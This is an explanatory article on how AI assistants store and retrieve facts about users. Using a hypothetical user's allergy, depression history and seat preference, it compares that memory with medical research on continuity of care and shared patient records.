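# How much an AI assistant should remember about its user

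## How an assistant stores and reuses what it learns about a person

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for someone who writes or speaks to it in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. At first these assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user who had explained a nut allergy on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. In April 2024, OpenAI made ChatGPT able to save facts and use them in later chats, according to *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 post on the history of the feature. Claude and Gemini can now do the same.

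Persistent memory is the information about a user that an assistant's software keeps after a conversation ends and supplies to the model in later ones. Deciding how much to keep is hard because stored facts have both benefits and risks. They save users from repeating themselves and improve some answers, but they make other answers worse and can reach people who were never meant to have them.

### Three things that share the name "memory"

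People use "memory" for at least three parts of an AI assistant. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes what the model learned in training, the input it is processing now, and what the application stores for later.

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that training sets and ordinary use does not change. The weights let a model explain that penicillin is an antibiotic, but they hold nothing about the particular person asking, and telling the assistant about an allergy does not alter them. Conversations can still affect the weights more slowly, through later training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting for this is on. That process is separate from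 the one that lets ChatGPT recall a user's allergy next week.

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. A model keeps nothing between requests, so even within one conversation, the application sends it the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. Loomba and Leong repeat the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form new memories. Context windows have grown, but models can still overlook a detail in the middle of a long input. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of research on memory in people and machines, also cites cost, and concludes that the window suits immediate instructions better than long-term storage. It calls the three parts parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

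An assistant's persistent memory is held in external memory, which the application saves, usually as text in files or a database. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that this kind of storage is usually readable and easy to update, but that its value depends heavily on how well the software builds and searches it. A stored fact changes an answer only when the software copies it into the context window, so when an assistant "remembers" someone, the model is reading notes that other software selected.

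### How a remark becomes a note

Over a year or so, a hypothetical user named Ruth tells her assistant that she is allergic to penicillin, that she was treated for depression some years ago, and that she prefers aisle seats on planes.

Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, describes a loop of four steps that most designs follow: capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance.

An assistant's software first searches a conversation for facts worth keeping. Sometimes the user tells it what to keep ("remember that I like aisle seats"), and sometimes a model picks out candidates unprompted. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse what they have stored, ChatGPT may extract facts at each turn of a conversation, and Claude may do so at the end of a session. The result is often a memory item, one stored statement about the user, such as "allergic to penicillin".

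The first version of ChatGPT's memory relied on strong cues such as "remember that". It would probably have stored Ruth's seat preference if she phrased it as an instruction, but probably not a passing mention of depression. When OpenAI announced the feature in February 2024, it said it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information such as health details unless the user explicitly asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). That rule would have kept Ruth's depression out, but it also covered her penicillin allergy, the only one of the three facts whose absence could hurt her. In the more permissive wording of the current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

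Since 2025 ChatGPT has also had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that uses many past chats to write a memory profile, a summary of the user. The process needs no cue, and it revises the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A profile of Ruth might read: "Travels often and likes aisle seats. Allergic to penicillin. Has a history of depression." The facts are the same, but they are now part of a passage that the software rewrites, so it is less obvious where each one came from. Depending on the user's plan and region, OpenAI also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, so ChatGPT could in principle learn something Ruth never typed from a pharmacy receipt in her inbox.

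Plain text is enough to store what an assistant learns about a person. Many systems add an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that software can find related texts by comparing their numbers. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits", though the two phrases share no words.

Maintenance is how the software handles notes that age or contradict each other. Loomba and Leong imagine a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The restaurant tips should change, but the fact that the user once lived in Delhi may still be useful. They also imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake, leading the system to conclude that the allergy has gone. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake about her penicillin allergy if she asked about the dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin,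 that a doctor had prescribed for her son.

### How the note gets back to the model

The simplest design puts everything in. Pulipaka and colleagues write the store for one user as a set of statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, and the new question as q. The text that the model receives is then

prompt = [all memory items, then the question], or p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. If Ruth asks about a tooth, the model gets something like this:

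> About the user: allergic to penicillin; had treatment for depression; prefers aisle seats.
>
> Question: I have an abscess. Which antibiotic will my dentist probably give me?

According to the same paper, instructions that outsiders have extracted from commercial chatbots suggest that the usual practice is to add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The great advantage is that the allergy is always included, but so is every other memory in the set. When Ruth asks for help with a cover letter, the note about her depression comes before the job advert in the model's input.

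The alternative is to fetch only what seems relevant:

prompt = [the items that match the question, then the question].

The software computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the embedding of each stored item, and copies the closest few items into the context window. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows; the nearer it is to 1, the more alike the texts. The software can also use criteria other than similarity of meaning. Rijo describes a 2023 experiment, "Generative Agents", in which researchers at Stanford University and Google gave 25 simulated characters a stream of written observations and scored each observation for recency, importance and relevance. Under this scheme, Ruth's allergy, which she mentioned once and long ago, would score low for recency but high for importance, while the seat preference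 from last month's trip would score high for recency but low for importance.

Fetching notes by search keeps Ruth's depression out of her cover letter. It should still bring up the depression when she writes that she has slept badly for a month, where it is clearly relevant. However, the search can miss a note that matters. A question that contains the word "antibiotic" closely matches a note about her penicillin allergy, but "what will they give me for this tooth?" is a weaker match. If the search misses the allergy, neither Ruth nor the model has any sign that something is missing.

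ChatGPT mixes the approaches. According to an OpenAI help page, it does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for context when this is likely to help. Another help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The page also advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to remember, which implies that recall from old chats is patchy.

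Another design lets an agent, an assistant that can also take actions such as sending email or making purchases, organize its own memory files. Anthropic's memory tool, which Rijo describes, gives Claude a directory and six commands for viewing, creating, editing, renaming and deleting files in it. Claude requests an operation, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a folder of notes for each project and loads the index file at the start of every session, but only its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Such an agent working for Ruth might keep a short index always loaded ("health: see file; travel: see file") and open the travel file when she asks for a flight to Lisbon.

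Ruth's third fact, "prefers aisle seats", matters more when the assistant is an agent than when it is a chatbot, which can only mention aisle seats. An agent with that fact in its context can select an aisle seat on the airline's booking form, without Ruth bringing it up and perhaps without her watching.

### Memory in use at the end of 2026

Memory is now an ordinary feature of the main chatbots. OpenAI says its system serves hundreds of millions of users over periods of years. In June 2026 it began moving ChatGPT to a version built on dreaming alone, starting with paying users in the United States. It planned to extend this version to free users over the following weeks, having cut the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. Gemini stores "saved info" and can refer to past chats, while Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, according to Rijo. All three offer some way to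 view what is stored or switch memory off.

Personal agents that run all the time are much newer. Meta launched one, Muse, on September 8, 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Regular use was much lower, at least early on. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, show that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in some way.

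OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. In the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a dot will learn more about its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work the longer they work together. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the advertised uses, so Ruth's aisle seat is close to the intended use. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots on December 2 to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan worldwide, including in Europe. Anthropic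 has had its own agent, Claude Duet, in research preview since October 21.

Some people run their own agents instead of using a company's. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source programs that run on a user's own hardware or a cheap rented server, with access to email, calendar and files. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw set-up tracks the expiry dates of his groceries, summarises his email and vacuums chosen rooms. Such an agent is built around a plain text file, often named something like soul.md, that sets out its character, its values and what it must not do without asking.

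### Four choices inside one question

The products above show that designers make at least four decisions about what an assistant remembers, and that these decisions can vary independently. A single setting between nothing and everything therefore can't describe how much an assistant should remember.

One question is which facts to keep. OpenAI's 2024 rule about health details addressed it, but Ruth's allergy shows that a rule based on categories can cover a fact it shouldn't.

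Designers also have to decide how long an assistant should keep facts about a person. Amazon's memory service for developers keeps the raw record of a conversation for 30 days by default and builds its long-term memory separately, Rijo notes. An allergy may matter for decades, while a seat preference can change after a knee operation. Keeping a fact for a fixed time also depends on being able to delete it, which is harder than it sounds.

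An assistant can also limit the tasks for which it uses a fact. Claude, for example, keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has an option that confines memory to a single project. A user might want the assistant to consider her depression when she asks about sleep but not when she asks for help with job applications. The assistant can follow both preferences without deleting anything if it sorts its notes by purpose.

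The last choice is where to keep the store, which affects who can read it. The same three sentences about Ruth could sit on a company's servers, in an app developer's database, or on a computer in her flat. The model would receive the same prompt in each case and could give the same answer, but a thief, a court or an employer would have to get the sentences from a different place.

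## What seeing the same doctor does for patients

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether people do better when the person advising them already knows them. Some patients see one family doctor for most of their lives and others see whoever is free, and health systems keep records of what happens to both. Researchers can use those records to estimate the effect of a long acquaintance, though the estimate depends a good deal on their methods.

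### Kinds of continuity and a way to measure them

Treatment by people who know the patient's history is usually called continuity of care. In *Continuity of care*, Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003) reviewed 583 documents from family medicine, nursing, mental health and other fields, and found the same three kinds of continuity in each.

Informational continuity means that whoever treats a patient has the earlier record and uses it. Ruth has this if she takes her abscess to an unfamiliar clinic and the dentist sees "allergic to penicillin" on the screen. Management continuity means that everyone treating a condition follows one plan and adapts it as the patient's needs change, so that Ruth's general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) and her psychiatrist do not prescribe conflicting treatments. Relational continuity is a lasting relationship between a patient and one or more clinicians.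 A GP who treated Ruth during her depression may notice when she starts to look the way she did before it.

Haggerty and colleagues point out that written records tend to cover the medical condition, while knowledge of a patient's preferences, values and circumstances usually builds up in the clinician's memory. A patient who changes doctors can lose that knowledge even if the new doctor receives the complete record.

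An assistant's persistent memory is most like informational continuity. Studies of patients' health mostly measure relational continuity, which combines information with trust and a sense of responsibility, so we can't tell directly from their results what the patient's record contributes by itself.

Most of these studies don't observe the relationship either. They count visits. The commonest measure is the Usual Provider of Care index, or UPC:

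UPC = visits to the usual doctor ÷ all visits to doctors in the same period.

If Ruth saw a doctor ten times in two years, and six of those visits were to her own GP, her UPC is 6/10 = 0.6. The index is easy to calculate but crude. Someone who went twice, both times to the same GP, scores 1.0, while someone who saw the same GP at 18 of 20 visits scores only 0.9, though they presumably know the doctor much better.

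### What the reviews found

Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Continuity of care with doctors*, looked for every study since 1996 that compared continuity with death rates. They found 22, from nine countries. In 18 of them, patients with more continuity had lower death rates. Three found no link and one had mixed results.

That count shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The reviewers could not pool the results because the studies measured continuity over periods ranging from a weekend in hospital to 17 years. Where studies reported the size of the effect, it was generally small, though in the same range as the effects of some medical treatments.

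All 22 studies were observational, meaning the researchers recorded who had continuity but did not assign it. The results could therefore reflect reverse causality, in which failing health changes continuity. A dying patient may move in with a daughter in another town, need more specialists, or be unable to wait for the usual doctor. Or a worried doctor may ask the patient to come back every week. The American study with mixed results seems to be an example. Continuity was associated with higher mortality when the researchers calculated it from insurance claims, but with lower mortality when they asked the patients.

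The results also depend on which doctors are counted. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, followed 51,717 people taking diabetes drugs in Lower Austria. When they counted visits to all kinds of doctor, patients who concentrated their visits on fewer doctors died more often. When they counted only GP visits, the association disappeared. A patient with diabetes who sees an eye specialist and a kidney specialist scores lower for continuity when all doctors are counted, but may be getting better care.

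*Primary medical care continuity and patient mortality* (Baker, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), a second review, covered only primary care, the part of medicine patients turn to first. Twelve of its 13 studies measured deaths from all causes, and nine of the twelve found lower mortality with more continuity. Two found no effect, and in one the direction depended on the measure. Ten of the 13 studies were already in the 2018 review, so the evidence is only partly new. Researchers had suggested that doctors who know their patients take more responsibility for them and that patients trust such doctors more, but Baker and colleagues note that none of the studies investigated these explanations.

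The most recent of the three reviews, *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025), included 18 studies of ordinary GP patients, with more than 15 million people. It concludes that higher continuity probably reduces premature deaths and hospital admissions by 10–15% each, and emergency department visits by 10–20%. It rates the certainty of each estimate as moderate. It also mentions that familiarity could do harm, because a GP who feels for a patient may put off raising a difficult subject and so diagnose an illness late.

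The estimate for deaths is based on only four studies. Two of these are Norwegian, count deaths in the same year and supply 94% of the participants, so confidence in the estimate depends largely on how reliable the Norwegian figures are.

### Four and a half million Norwegians

Since 2001 Norway has given almost every resident a named GP. Patients can change GP twice a year, and their medical record usually goes with them. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) grouped the 4,552,978 people who did not change GP during 2018 by how long they had been with that GP. It used national registers to identify who had an out-of-hours consultation, had an acute hospital admission or died that year. Because the study measured continuity in years rather than visits, many appointments shortly before death could not distort the measure.

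The results are odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of an event by another's. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The comparison group here is people who had been with their GP for one year, so a value of 1 means the same odds as theirs, and 0.75 means odds a quarter lower. The first three columns of results in the table are adjusted for differences between the patients and between their GPs.

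| Years with the same GP | Out-of-hours care | Acute admission | Death | Death, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 4–5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| 6–10 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| 11–15 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| More than 15 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 4.03 |

The study included so many people that chance has little effect on the results, and the 95% confidence interval for the last adjusted odds ratio for death is 0.70 to 0.80. Death within a single year is rare enough that the odds ratio is nearly a ratio of risks. If 10 in 1,000 people with a new GP die in a year, then under the model about 7.5 in 1,000 similar people who have had their GP for more than 15 years would die. Out-of-hours visits are more common, so their odds ratio slightly exaggerates the difference. An odds ratio of 0.70 means a chance of about 15% instead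 of 20%.

The right-hand column seems to show the opposite. Before adjustment, people who had kept a GP for more than 15 years had four times the odds of dying. They were much older, 56 on average against 35, and had more chronic illness. The age gap is partly because nobody under 15 can have had a GP for that long. In the raw counts, 1.4% of them died, against 0.7% of people with a one-year relationship, an odds ratio of about 2. The figure of 4.03 is higher because it comes from a model that groups patients by GP, and so gives more weight to comparisons between long-standing and new patients of the same doctor.

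To adjust for such differences, the researchers estimated how the odds of death vary with a patient's age, sex, education, country of birth, recorded illness, frequency of GP visits and how urban their municipality is. They then compared long and short relationships with all of these held equal. In effect, they compared two 70-year-olds with diabetes, one with a familiar GP and one with a new one. This adjustment alone lowers the odds ratio for death from 4.03 to 0.76. Adding facts about the GP, such as age, specialist training and number of patients, lowers it only to 0.75.

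The apparent benefit therefore emerges only after the model removes a much larger difference in the opposite direction, and its reliability depends on the quality of the data on age and health. The illness score is based on diagnoses made in hospitals and by specialists, and it omits psychiatric conditions. The model also does not account for smoking.

Sandvik and colleagues take the steady fall from one row to the next as a sign that continuity causes the benefit, since a causal effect would be expected to produce this dose-response pattern. But a hidden difference between patients could produce the same pattern if it also grew with each year of the relationship. People who stay with one GP for 15 years have mostly stayed in one place and had no serious falling-out with the doctor. Some people with less settled lives leave the group every year, and those who remain may be healthier for reasons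 unrelated to their GP.

The timing also raises doubt about whether a doctor's knowledge of the patient explains the whole effect. In a survey of 133 Norwegian GPs that Sandvik and colleagues cite, it took at least one year, and often five, to get to know a patient thoroughly. If that knowledge explained everything, the odds of death should level off after about five years, but they keep falling past fifteen. Other researchers surveyed 8,068 older Americans and found no dose-response pattern after adjusting for differences between the patients.

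The Norwegian study could exaggerate the effect because the researchers left out 748,058 people who changed GP during 2018. Only a living person can change GP, so this removed mostly survivors. If people with a new GP are more likely to switch again, which seems plausible, the exclusion makes short relationships look more dangerous than they are. The study's treatment of nursing home residents has the opposite bias. They stay on their old GP's list although another doctor looks after them, so some very frail people are counted as having long relationships that have effectively ended.

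### Measuring the doctor instead of the patient

Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021) argue in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* that the commonly used Usual Provider of Care (UPC) index overstates the effect of continuity. Someone who suddenly can't breathe sees whichever doctor is available instead of waiting for their regular GP, and may well end up in hospital. The illness both lowers the patient's UPC and raises the chance of admission, so low continuity would look harmful even if it had no effect.

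To fix this, they score each patient by the continuity that the *other* patients of the same GP receive. In their example, patients A, B and C share a GP. A sees that GP at 8 of 10 visits, B at 3 of 7 and C at 12 of 12. B's ordinary UPC is 3/7, or 0.43. B's new score uses only A's and C's visits, which gives (8 + 12)/(10 + 12), or 0.91. This GP evidently offers plenty of continuity, so B's low UPC probably reflects B's own health or choices.

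They calculated both indexes for 757,873 people aged 60 to 90, using visits in 2016 and 2017, and compared them with admissions and deaths in 2018. Both averaged about 0.78. A rise of 0.2 in the ordinary index went with 8.3% lower mortality, but the new index had no association with mortality. For emergency admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent, the reduction was 8.1% with the ordinary index and 1.9% with the new one. For all emergency admissions, it was 5.8% and 1.6%.

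This is the second of the Norwegian studies behind the 2025 estimate for deaths. Engström and colleagues quote its 8.3% figure but leave out the result that showed no effect.

The new index also has a weakness, because it measures what a practice offers. A patient who has built a close relationship with a GP gets the same kind of averaged score as one who never tried to, which probably makes any real benefit look smaller. GPs who offer more continuity may also attract more patients with chronic illness, as Hetlevik and colleagues acknowledge, and that would hide some of the benefit too. Even so, the stricter measure still shows a modest reduction in admissions, though it no longer shows one in deaths.

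### A randomised trial, and doctors who leave

Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the effect of continuity from the effect of the kind of person who has it, but hardly any studies have used it. Pereira Gray and colleagues list three randomised trials, two of them about midwives, and none of the three measured deaths.

The trial outside midwifery dates from 1984. It randomly assigned 776 men aged 55 and over to care with or without a regular practitioner at a clinic of the US Veterans Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces. Over 18 months, emergency admissions were 20% in the group with a regular practitioner and 39% in the group without. Hospital stays averaged 15.5 days in the first group and 25.5 in the second. The men with a regular practitioner also thought their practitioners more knowledgeable and thorough.

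Because the men were randomly assigned to continuity or discontinuity, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is much wider than any in the registers. One reason may be that the trial compared continuity with deliberate discontinuity, whereas most patients without perfect continuity still see a familiar doctor some of the time. It was also a single trial of older men in one health system, conducted more than forty years ago.

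Giving patients a named doctor seems to achieve little on its own. Sandvik and colleagues describe a 2014 British scheme that gave patients aged 75 and over a named GP. An evaluation in 139 practices after two years found that patients saw the same doctor no more often than before and that acute admissions had not fallen.

Doctors who retire or close their practices provide another test, because their patients lose a familiar doctor through no choice or illness of their own. Monsees and Westphal (2025), in *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, used insurance claims to follow 383,502 German patients of 7,376 GPs who stopped practising between 2012 and 2016. They compared each patient's care after the GP left with their care a year and a half before the departure. They used patients whose GP had not yet left to estimate what would have changed anyway.

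Most people found a new GP quickly, after 1.1 quarters on average, but they were less likely to see one regularly. Before their old GP left, about 70% saw a GP in any given quarter. Afterwards the share settled about four percentage points lower. The new doctors also did fewer blood tests. New diagnoses of many chronic diseases rose briefly in the first quarter, perhaps because the doctors were entering known conditions into their own files, and then fell. Monsees and Westphal think that doctors were missing illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure.

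In the first year after a doctor left, emergency hospital visits rose by about 6%. Admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by about 16%, from a low base of 0.3% of patients per quarter, and returned to normal after about a year and a half.

Monsees and Westphal found no rise in mortality. That result deserves less weight than the others because their main sample includes only people insured without a break from 2010 to 2019, which excludes anyone who died in those years. They give the mortality estimate in an appendix figure.

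Some of the harm to these patients probably came from crowding rather than from losing a familiar doctor. Their new GPs' lists grew by about 7%, which left less time for each person. Patients who moved to a GP with more patients than their old one cut their visits about twice as much as those who moved to a GP with fewer.

Monsees and Westphal summarise similar studies elsewhere, which mostly had similar results. In the United States and Switzerland, patients whose doctor left made fewer visits to primary care and more to specialists, and the Swiss study also found no effect on mortality. In Denmark, where the authorities organise the handover, GP visits fell by only about 3%. Danish patients had more hospital stays for chronic conditions, possibly because the new doctor found problems needing treatment, which a doctor who has known a patient for 20 years can stop noticing.

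### Which patients gain most

Patients with serious chronic illness have the most obvious need for a doctor who knows them, and Norwegian register data partly support this. In *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues (2024) studied people with four conditions. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, were 47% more likely to die within two years if they saw their own GP at fewer than a quarter of their visits for the disease than if they did so at three quarters or more. The 47% is probably too high, because the study uses the ordinary index and sudden crises are common in lung disease. The researchers also found links for heart failure and diabetes, but none for asthma. The asthma patients were 48 years old on average and only 2.1% of them died, so a small effect would have been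 hard to detect. A change of named GP made no significant difference to the pattern, and the researchers attribute this partly to the record passing to the new doctor.

Older people who need help at home also seem to benefit, although the results are odd. Caughey, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care*, studied 84,063 Australians, averaging 81 years old, in their first months of home care. Those whose main GP was someone they had seen before had 20% fewer unplanned hospital admissions and 28% fewer fracture admissions than those whose main GP was new to them. But people who kept the same main GP as before had only 7% fewer unplanned admissions, even though they should have done best if familiarity protected patients.

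The association also varied with patients' education. Using their stricter index, Hetlevik and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in a GP's continuity was associated with 2.6% fewer emergency admissions among patients with only primary schooling, 1.3% fewer among those with secondary schooling, and no detectable change among those with higher education. They suggest that well-educated patients know how to get continuity even from a practice that makes it difficult, while others depend on the practice to arrange it. The pattern did not hold for admissions that outpatient care can prevent.

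The German departures suggest that the sickest patients may not always have the most to lose. Younger patients cut back their GP visits more than older patients did. Hospital visits rose among patients with no recorded chronic disease, but not among those with one. They also rose among patients whose GP had worked alone, but not among those whose GP had worked in a group practice.

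## How much of the clinical benefit comes from the record alone

The German patients whose GPs stopped practising probably lost part of their record along with a familiar doctor, so their experience can't show what a record does by itself. English general practice nearly separates the two, because a patient may see any of several doctors in a practice who share one set of notes.

### The same record with a different doctor

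*Continuity of Care Increases Physician Productivity in Primary Care* (Kajaria-Montag, Freeman and Scholtes, 2022) analysed 11.3 million face-to-face consultations in 381 English practices between 2007 and 2017. It defined a patient's regular doctor as the one the patient had seen most often in the previous two years, and included only adults with at least three consultations in that time. Half of the consultations were with the regular doctor and half with a colleague. The study measured the time until the patient next saw a doctor at the practice, which it treated as a sign of how well the first visit had dealt with the problem.

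After a patient saw their regular doctor, the time until their next visit was 18.1% longer (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 19.2%). The median time between visits was 28 days, so the typical difference is about five days. Regular doctors achieved this without longer consultations.

The colleague would normally have had the same notes. Clinicians interviewed for *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care* described electronic records that staff can open across the practice, with important information flagged. Some of them thought this was enough for good care, and that most patients did not need to see the same person each time. The 18.1% is roughly what a familiar doctor adds to a shared record, which suggests that these clinicians were overlooking something. It doesn't measure the value of the record itself, because both groups of doctors had one.

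A doctor who has a patient's record may not have read it. English consultations last about ten minutes, and a doctor who has never met the patient must find the relevant lines among years of entries. Part of the regular doctor's advantage may therefore come from already knowing facts that are in the notes. An assistant might match that part, because software can search years of notes in seconds.

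Selection could distort the comparison in either direction. As in the Norwegian studies, urgent cases go to whichever doctor is free and often need an early return visit, which would make the regular doctors look better. But people with serious long-term illness try harder to see their own doctor, and they come back often whoever they see. The patients who saw their regular doctor were older, 61 on average against 56, and had more chronic conditions. On average, they returned slightly sooner, after 68 days against 71. On the logarithmic scale used in the study, which gives less weight to a few very long gaps, their time to return was already about 8% longer. Adjusting for age, illness, past visits and other differences raised this to 17%.

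The researchers arrived at the 18.1% by using an instrumental variable to deal with differences that the records do not show. An instrumental variable here is something that affects which doctor a patient sees but should not otherwise affect when the patient returns. They chose how easily a doctor's other regular patients could see that doctor in the same week, compared with usual. If Ruth's GP happens to have a quiet week, Ruth is more likely to get an appointment with her, for reasons unrelated to how ill Ruth is. A flu outbreak could still both fill the appointment book and make Ruth ill, so the model also accounts for how soon the doctor's other patients came back.

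Urgent illness does not seem to explain the result either. Among patients who received an antibiotic, or who had been to an emergency department in the previous week, the gap was still 12–13% longer after seeing the regular doctor.

The exact size is less certain than the narrow confidence interval implies. An earlier draft, *Continuity of Care Increases Clinical Productivity in Primary Care* (2021), used the same number of consultations but reported 13.2%. Part of the increase since then comes from converting logarithms to percentages differently, and the rest from changes to the analysis. A longer gap between consultations is also only indirect evidence of better care, because a familiar doctor could be either solving problems or dismissing them. Kajaria-Montag and colleagues consider it an advantage that doctors who know a patient are more willing to wait and see, because this avoids needless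 treatment.

Older patients gained the most. On the logarithmic scale, which slightly understates the percentages, the gap grew by 7% for patients aged 18 to 25 and by 23% for those over 85. It grew by 13% for people with no chronic condition and by about 17% for those with two to four. Mental health made less difference, with the gap growing by 17.5% for patients with a recorded condition and by 15.2% for the rest. The researchers estimate that patients would have needed up to 5.2% fewer consultations if every practice had offered as much continuity as the top tenth and prioritized the patients who gained most from it.

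They offer four explanations, and the data cannot divide the effect among them:

- **Familiarity.** A regular doctor notices changes and knows things that are often unrecorded. GPs told the researchers that they can often see at a glance whether one of their regular patients is seriously ill.
- **Trust.** Patients tell a familiar doctor more and are likelier to follow the advice.
- **Responsibility.** A regular doctor will probably have to deal with whatever goes wrong next, while a colleague can do the minimum and pass the patient on.
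- **Thoroughness.** A regular doctor has a reason to deal with several problems in one visit, to save another appointment later.

Better notes could supply some of the familiarity, but doctors have reasons to leave things out. *What do patients and clinicians think about continuity in general practice* cites earlier research in which GPs thought notes conveyed the subjective detail of a consultation poorly. GPs may also have written down fewer impressions since patients in England gained online access to their records. Ruth's GP may know that she jokes when she is frightened, but hesitate to put that in a record she can read.

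### What sharing records achieves

Other studies rule out the effect of the relationship by looking at patients treated by clinicians they don't know, who may or may not have access to records from elsewhere. Americans call the electronic sharing of records between hospitals and clinics health information exchange.

Hersh, Totten and colleagues (2015), in *Outcomes From Health Information Exchange*, found 34 studies of its effects. The table gives their main results.

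| Outcome | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 6 | Fewer tests in all four emergency department studies; mixed results in two outpatient studies |
| X-rays and scans | 9 | Fewer in all seven emergency department studies; a fall in one outpatient study and no change in the other |
| Hospital admissions | 8 | A fall in five, no fall in three |
| Readmissions | 2 | A fall in one, no fall in the other |
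| Emergency department costs | 2 | Lower cost per patient in both |
| Quality of outpatient care | 3 | Better in two; in the third, staff found more problems with patients' medication but did not solve them |
| Deaths and illness | 0 | – |

The reviewers rate this evidence as low in strength. Most of the studies used existing data, and most came from a small number of exchange systems. Only two were randomised trials, each of a narrow use of shared data, and neither showed a benefit. No study was designed to look for harm.

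*Interoperable Electronic Health Records and Health Information Exchanges* (2019), a later review by Dobrow, Bytautas and colleagues, counted 522 results from 113 studies, of which 57% were positive and 22% negative. Only nine results concerned patients' health, of which six were positive and three mixed or neutral. Another nine concerned safety, of which five were positive and four mixed or neutral. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one.

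The effect of a record is hard to measure because doctors choose when to open it. *Integrated Health Record Viewers and Reduction in Duplicate Medical Imaging* (Yuan, Price and colleagues, 2022) studied 892 visits by people who had recently left the US armed forces and moved to the veterans' health system. Their new clinicians could see their military medical records through a viewer. A scan counted as a possible duplicate if the patient had had the same kind of scan, on the same part of the body, in the previous 90 days. Clinicians ordered possible duplicates at 7.9% of the visits where they opened the viewer and 7.8% of those where they did not, so the viewer appeared to make no difference.

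However, clinicians may open old records mainly for complicated patients, who are also more likely to need a scan. The researchers therefore compared clinicians who had used the viewer in the previous six months with those who had not. The first group ordered duplicate scans at 6.1% of visits, and the second at 11.2%. After adjustment, the first group's odds of ordering a duplicate were less than half the second's (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.78). Clinicians who use the viewer may also be more careful in other ways, though the adjustment accounts for how often each had ordered scans before.

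A stored record should help most in emergencies, because the patient may be unable to speak and the doctor has usually never met them. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* (Bowden and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 22 studies of unscheduled care, such as emergency departments and out-of-hours clinics. In a New York study, information was missing for a third of emergency patients, and it was important in a third of those cases, or about one emergency patient in nine.

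Even so, doctors often did not open the record. They opened it in about 24% of emergency visits in an Israeli system and 7% in Memphis. In the English services that took part in an early scheme, they opened it in 4% of all encounters, or 21% of those where the patient had a shared record.

Bowden and Coiera found that none of the 22 studies properly measured the effect on the quality or safety of care, and they conclude that the evidence is weak largely because nobody has looked for it. The existing evidence is mostly clinicians' opinion. Evaluators of the English scheme reported that it played a rare but important role in preventing medication errors. In Scotland, where the shared summary covers little more than medicines and bad reactions to them, over 81% of clinicians surveyed called it helpful, and they said it changed what they did about one time in five. They valued it most for patients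 who were confused or took several medicines, and also mentioned patients with allergies. That summary would include Ruth's penicillin allergy but not her history of depression. However, 36% of the Scottish clinicians had come across a medicines list that did not match what the patient told them.

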